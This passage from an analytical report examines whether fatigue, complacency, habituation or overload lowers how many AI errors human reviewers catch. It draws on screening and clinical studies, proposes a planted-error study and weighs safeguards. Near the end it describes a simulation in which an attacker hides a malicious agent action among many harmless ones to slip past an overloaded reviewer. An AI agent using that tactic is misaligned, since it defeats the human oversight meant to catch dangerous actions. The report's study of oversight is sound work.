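Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that the effects of AI on thinking are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that authorising an agent's actions is more demanding than judging a search result. They also cite users' own accounts and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But neither kind of evidence can show whether a reviewer catches fewer errors in the eighth hour than in the first.

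### Do tired reviewers choose the easiest response?

*Temporal effects in a security inspection task* (Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, 2007) provides the clearest sign of a drift over several hours. Certified screeners inspected X-ray images for four hours, or until they had seen 1,000. By the fourth hour they detected fewer threats and raised fewer false alarms. Their sensitivity had not changed, but they had become more inclined to answer that a bag was safe.

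Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, found a similar drift during real work at an international airport. Over sessions of up to an hour, screeners worked slightly faster and sent slightly fewer bags for a manual search. Clearing a bag was easier than rejecting it, which required screeners to mark the suspicious item and assign it to a category. The researchers think that screeners changed their behaviour to save mental resources, not because those resources had run out.

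Professionals with more varied cases have not shown the same drift. Swedish nurses late in a shift chose their usual urgency rating about as often as nurses at the start of one, and American judges agreed with prosecutors at a steady rate throughout their sessions.

Some people also compensate for tiredness. In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tested 49 people at either 5am or 5pm on the life-support simulation that Manzey and colleagues used. The 5am group monitored the system more, as did the students who had stayed awake all night in the earlier experiment. Both results concern sleepiness, though, and people may not make the same extra effort on an ordinary afternoon.

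### Is accepting the easiest response?

Accepting is easiest for drafted replies and AI agents' permission prompts, but not for interruptive drug alerts, which take less effort to dismiss.

Time pressure can make people rely on AI more even when they are not tired. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in computational pathology that measured how far 28 participants moved from their own estimates towards the AI's. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully, the average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. This scale does not distinguish good advice from bad, so it doesn't measure how many extra errors people accepted.

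In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who took longer over a decision were more likely to reject the advice, whether it was right or wrong. This fits the idea that accepting is the quick response. But people may take longer because they already doubt the advice, so slowing everyone down would not necessarily improve their decisions. Participants also tended to follow wrong advice more often when the stakes were higher. The checking rule predicts the opposite, since checking is more worthwhile when an error would be more serious.

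### Do reviewers miss more errors?

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of the whole argument with trained professionals. Thirty-six active-duty military personnel stayed awake for about 24 hours and searched sonar images of the ocean floor for threats in four sessions. In three of the sessions, an automated system circled possible targets, and the personnel had to accept or reject each one.

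| | Rested (7am or 6pm) | After midnight | 7am the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Right suggestions rejected | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Main targets found | 79% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Minutes taken | 103 | 84 | 73 |

The operators became much sleepier and trusted the system less, but they did not accept more of its mistakes. They also finished faster and found no fewer targets.

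These results are evidence against a large rise in careless acceptance, but they don't rule out a smaller one. The operators had more practice by the later sessions, which could have offset their tiredness. The Bayes factor for a change in how often they accepted wrong suggestions was 1.01, which is no evidence either way. The operators also had little reason to accept suggestions out of laziness, because they had to outline the object, choose its type and rate their confidence whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion.

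In airport screening, a high workload seems to matter more than time alone. Screeners in the 2023 study detected a steady share of threats throughout a session when their workload was low or average, but a falling share when it was high. Buser and colleagues also describe a 2016 study by Meuter and Lacherez, in which screeners who inspected more than 5.4 images a minute detected 94% of threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. Screeners who worked more slowly showed no decline.

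Medical evidence for a general decline is mixed. Readers in the mammography trial found about as many cancers late in a batch as early, and colonoscopy studies have produced conflicting results on whether detection falls during the day.

In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. This supports the argument more directly, but the experiment did not separate tiredness from growing trust or haste.

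Rising approval rates are weaker evidence of falling scrutiny. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, analysed the same reviews of AI-written code that *Habituation at the Gate* used. They confirmed that reviewers approved more as they gained experience, but found no steady decline in four measures of the reviewers' comments, including technical detail and how often a comment asked a question or requested a change. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth of reviewers' experience and 17.5 in the last.

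The reviewers wrote fewer comments per review, but the comments were not noticeably worse. This is some evidence against a general loss of care. However, someone who approves code without reading it leaves no comment to analyse, so the measures could miss the most careless reviews.

### What each explanation predicts

Several mechanisms could lower the catch rate during a shift, and only some involve tiredness. They predict different timing and different remedies.

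| Mechanism | When the decline should appear | Direction | What should reverse it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Within minutes, mostly in the first half hour | More missed errors, often with fewer false rejections | A short break or interruption | A steady catch rate over the first half hour |
| Decision fatigue | As decisions accumulate | Towards whichever response is easiest | A break from making decisions | No change with the number of decisions when hours worked are equal |
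| Mental fatigue | Over hours | Less checking, especially where a check seems to achieve little | Rest or, for a while, a better reward | Fresh and tired reviewers doing equally well on the same cases |
| Automation complacency | After a run of right advice, whether that takes minutes or days | More acceptance of wrong advice | Seeing the software fail | No link between missed errors and the length of the run |
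| Habituation to alerts or prompts | Over many repetitions, often weeks | Towards the habitual response | A long gap, or prompts that look different | Full recovery after one night's sleep |
| Overload | Only when volume is high | Faster and less careful decisions | A lighter load | The same catch rate at high and low volume |

More than one cause can reduce scrutiny during the same shift. A pharmacist could become complacent over a quiet morning and then rush through a busy afternoon. If the pharmacist caught a smaller share of the AI's errors in the afternoon, the decline would look like fatigue even if the pharmacist was not tired.

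### How many errors would a decline add?

Suppose a reviewer sees 120 recommendations in a shift, 5% of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors. On average, 2.4 of the six errors get through. These rates and the even spread of errors over the shift are assumptions.

If the catch rate falls steadily from 60% to 54%, it averages 57%, and the reviewer misses 0.18 more errors per shift than if it had stayed at 60%. If it falls to 30%, it averages 45%, and the reviewer misses 0.9 more. The table also includes a reviewer who starts at 80% and one who starts and ends at the rates in Anthropic's experiment.

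| Catch rate over the shift | Average | Errors missed (of 6) | Missed because of the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% throughout | 60% | 2.40 | 0 |
| 60% falling to 54% | 57% | 2.58 | 0.18 |
| 60% falling to 30% | 45% | 3.30 | 0.90 |
| 80% falling to 50% | 65% | 2.10 | 0.90 |
| 17% falling to 5% | 11% | 5.34 | 0.36 |

A reviewer's overall catch rate can matter more than how much it declines during a shift. A reviewer whose catch rate falls steadily from 80% to 50% misses fewer errors than one who stays at 60% all day. An employer who looked only for decline would prefer the second reviewer, who misses more errors.

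The reviewer who starts by catching 17% of errors would miss almost five of the six even with no decline, and has little room to get worse. The experiment by Clegg and colleagues may be a real example. When the automated aid gave a wrong diagnosis, only 17% of participants' repairs were correct, compared with 89% when the aid was right and 66% when they later had no aid. Accuracy did not differ significantly between 5am and 5pm, but after wrong advice it was already too low to fall much further, so the lack of a difference doesn't show that participants checked the advice carefully.

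Performance may also vary more between people than within a session. In the 2023 airport study, differences between screeners explained about 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, workload, date and time of day combined. Screeners might therefore catch more threats with better training or selection than with shorter sessions.

A small decline can still matter in a large organisation. If each of 50 reviewers makes an extra 0.18 errors a day, that adds up to nine. The decline also matters more if errors cluster late in the shift, for example because the hardest cases arrive then.

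### A study that could decide the matter

Airport security already uses a method that would suit such a study. Software projects images of fictional threats onto some X-rays of real bags, so the airport knows which threats each screener misses. Buser and colleagues used this method to compare two randomly assigned groups of screeners. One group could work for up to an hour at a time, while the other changed position after about 20 minutes. Their average detection rates were 85.5% and 85.7%, respectively. But screeners in the first group could stop when they felt tired, which may have hidden a decline in detection.

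A similar study of AI advice could use pharmacists on staggered shifts. Some would work from 7am to 3pm and others from noon to 8pm, and each pharmacist would alternate between the two. Between noon and 3pm, the early group would have been at work for five to eight hours and the late group for no more than three. Software would assign each prescription at random to a pharmacist on duty, so both groups would see the same mix of cases at the same time of day.

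The software would also give recommendations that the researchers know are wrong at random times, and a second check would stop them from reaching patients. Random timing would put some of these errors after long runs of correct advice and others soon after an error that the pharmacist had caught. If the catch rate depended on the length of the preceding run but not on hours worked, complacency would be a better explanation than fatigue. The researchers could also randomly vary the number of prescriptions per hour to test for overload.

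Some planted errors should be obvious and others subtle, because a pharmacist whose attention has lapsed will miss both kinds. The researchers would also need to count the correct recommendations that pharmacists reject, to distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a change of criterion. Planted errors should be rare, like the fictional threats at the airport, which appeared in about 2% of images.

Recorded review time would help show whether tired pharmacists skip checks or do them less well. It should cover only the time a case is open and in use. In *Habituation at the Gate*, the median time between code submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but the increase was probably due to more waiting rather than more reading.

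The study would have to be large to detect a small decline. If the catch rate fell steadily from 60% to 54% over eight hours, the two groups would differ by only 3.75 percentage points during the overlap. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the study would need about 2,700 planted errors per group. With 50 pharmacists in each group and one planted error per pharmacist each afternoon, it would last about 11 weeks. Detecting a fall from 60% to 30% with the same probability would take only about 110 per group. These figures assume that decisions are independent, so a real study might need more planted errors.

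Half of the pharmacists could use an interface on which accepting takes as much work as rejecting, to test whether people increasingly choose the easiest response. If the early group missed more errors only when accepting was easier, the four-premise argument would have strong support. If both groups caught the same share of errors with either interface, and the confidence intervals were narrow, the argument would be wrong for this kind of work.

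### Which safeguards would help?

Breaks should help with mental fatigue and the vigilance decrement, but not with complacency. European rules require airport screeners to stop inspecting X-rays after 20 minutes and either rest or change tasks. Buser and colleagues report that the limit did not come from research on X-ray inspection, and suggest that 30 or 40 minutes may be acceptable. They also cite an experiment with novices in which three break schedules led to the same performance. Breaks may still be worthwhile because they reduce distress, but an employer should not assume they will raise the catch rate.

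Rotation can mean moving a reviewer to different work or bringing in a new reviewer to check the same software. A change of work should help if monotony is the problem. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest alternating between doing a task with AI and without it, which could preserve the skills people need to spot errors. A new reviewer has not yet seen a long run of correct advice, so they may be less complacent, but they may also be worse at judging that software's output.

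*Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals. However, long runs are normal when the software is accurate. If 1.5% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who makes no mistakes has about a 50% chance of accepting the next 46. An audit of such runs would mostly flag people who had done nothing wrong.

Limits on volume address overload, and results from airports and pathology suggest they could help where people work under pressure. Removing useless alerts could lighten doctors' load in the same way. Limits on volume would help less where pressure is rare. At the airport in the 2023 study, only 15% of images came at a high workload.

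For AI agents, limiting volume means letting more actions go ahead without review. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of dangerous actions through, while sending 64% of actions let 42% through. An attacker could also exploit an overloaded reviewer by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. With a filter that sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. These results depend on the assumed fatigue curve. If the reviewer's reliability stayed constant, reviewing everything would always catch the most.

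Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether people disagree with recommendations less as they tire. They cite the study of alerts by Ancker and colleagues, but that study did not measure tiredness. Tracking disagreement rates does not directly address any cause, and a falling rate is as ambiguous as a rising approval rate. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. For example, a reviewer could reject a few recommendations at random.

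Planted errors measure the catch rate directly, and feedback on them could also reduce complacency by reminding reviewers that the software can be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing one should trigger a break, rotation or retraining. This rule would often flag reviewers who aren't tired, since someone with a steady catch rate of 60% misses 40% of planted errors even when fresh. With two planted errors per shift, an employer would need 20 shifts to estimate one person's catch rate to within about 15 percentage points. Planted errors are therefore better for comparing interfaces, schedules and teams than for deciding when one person needs a rest.
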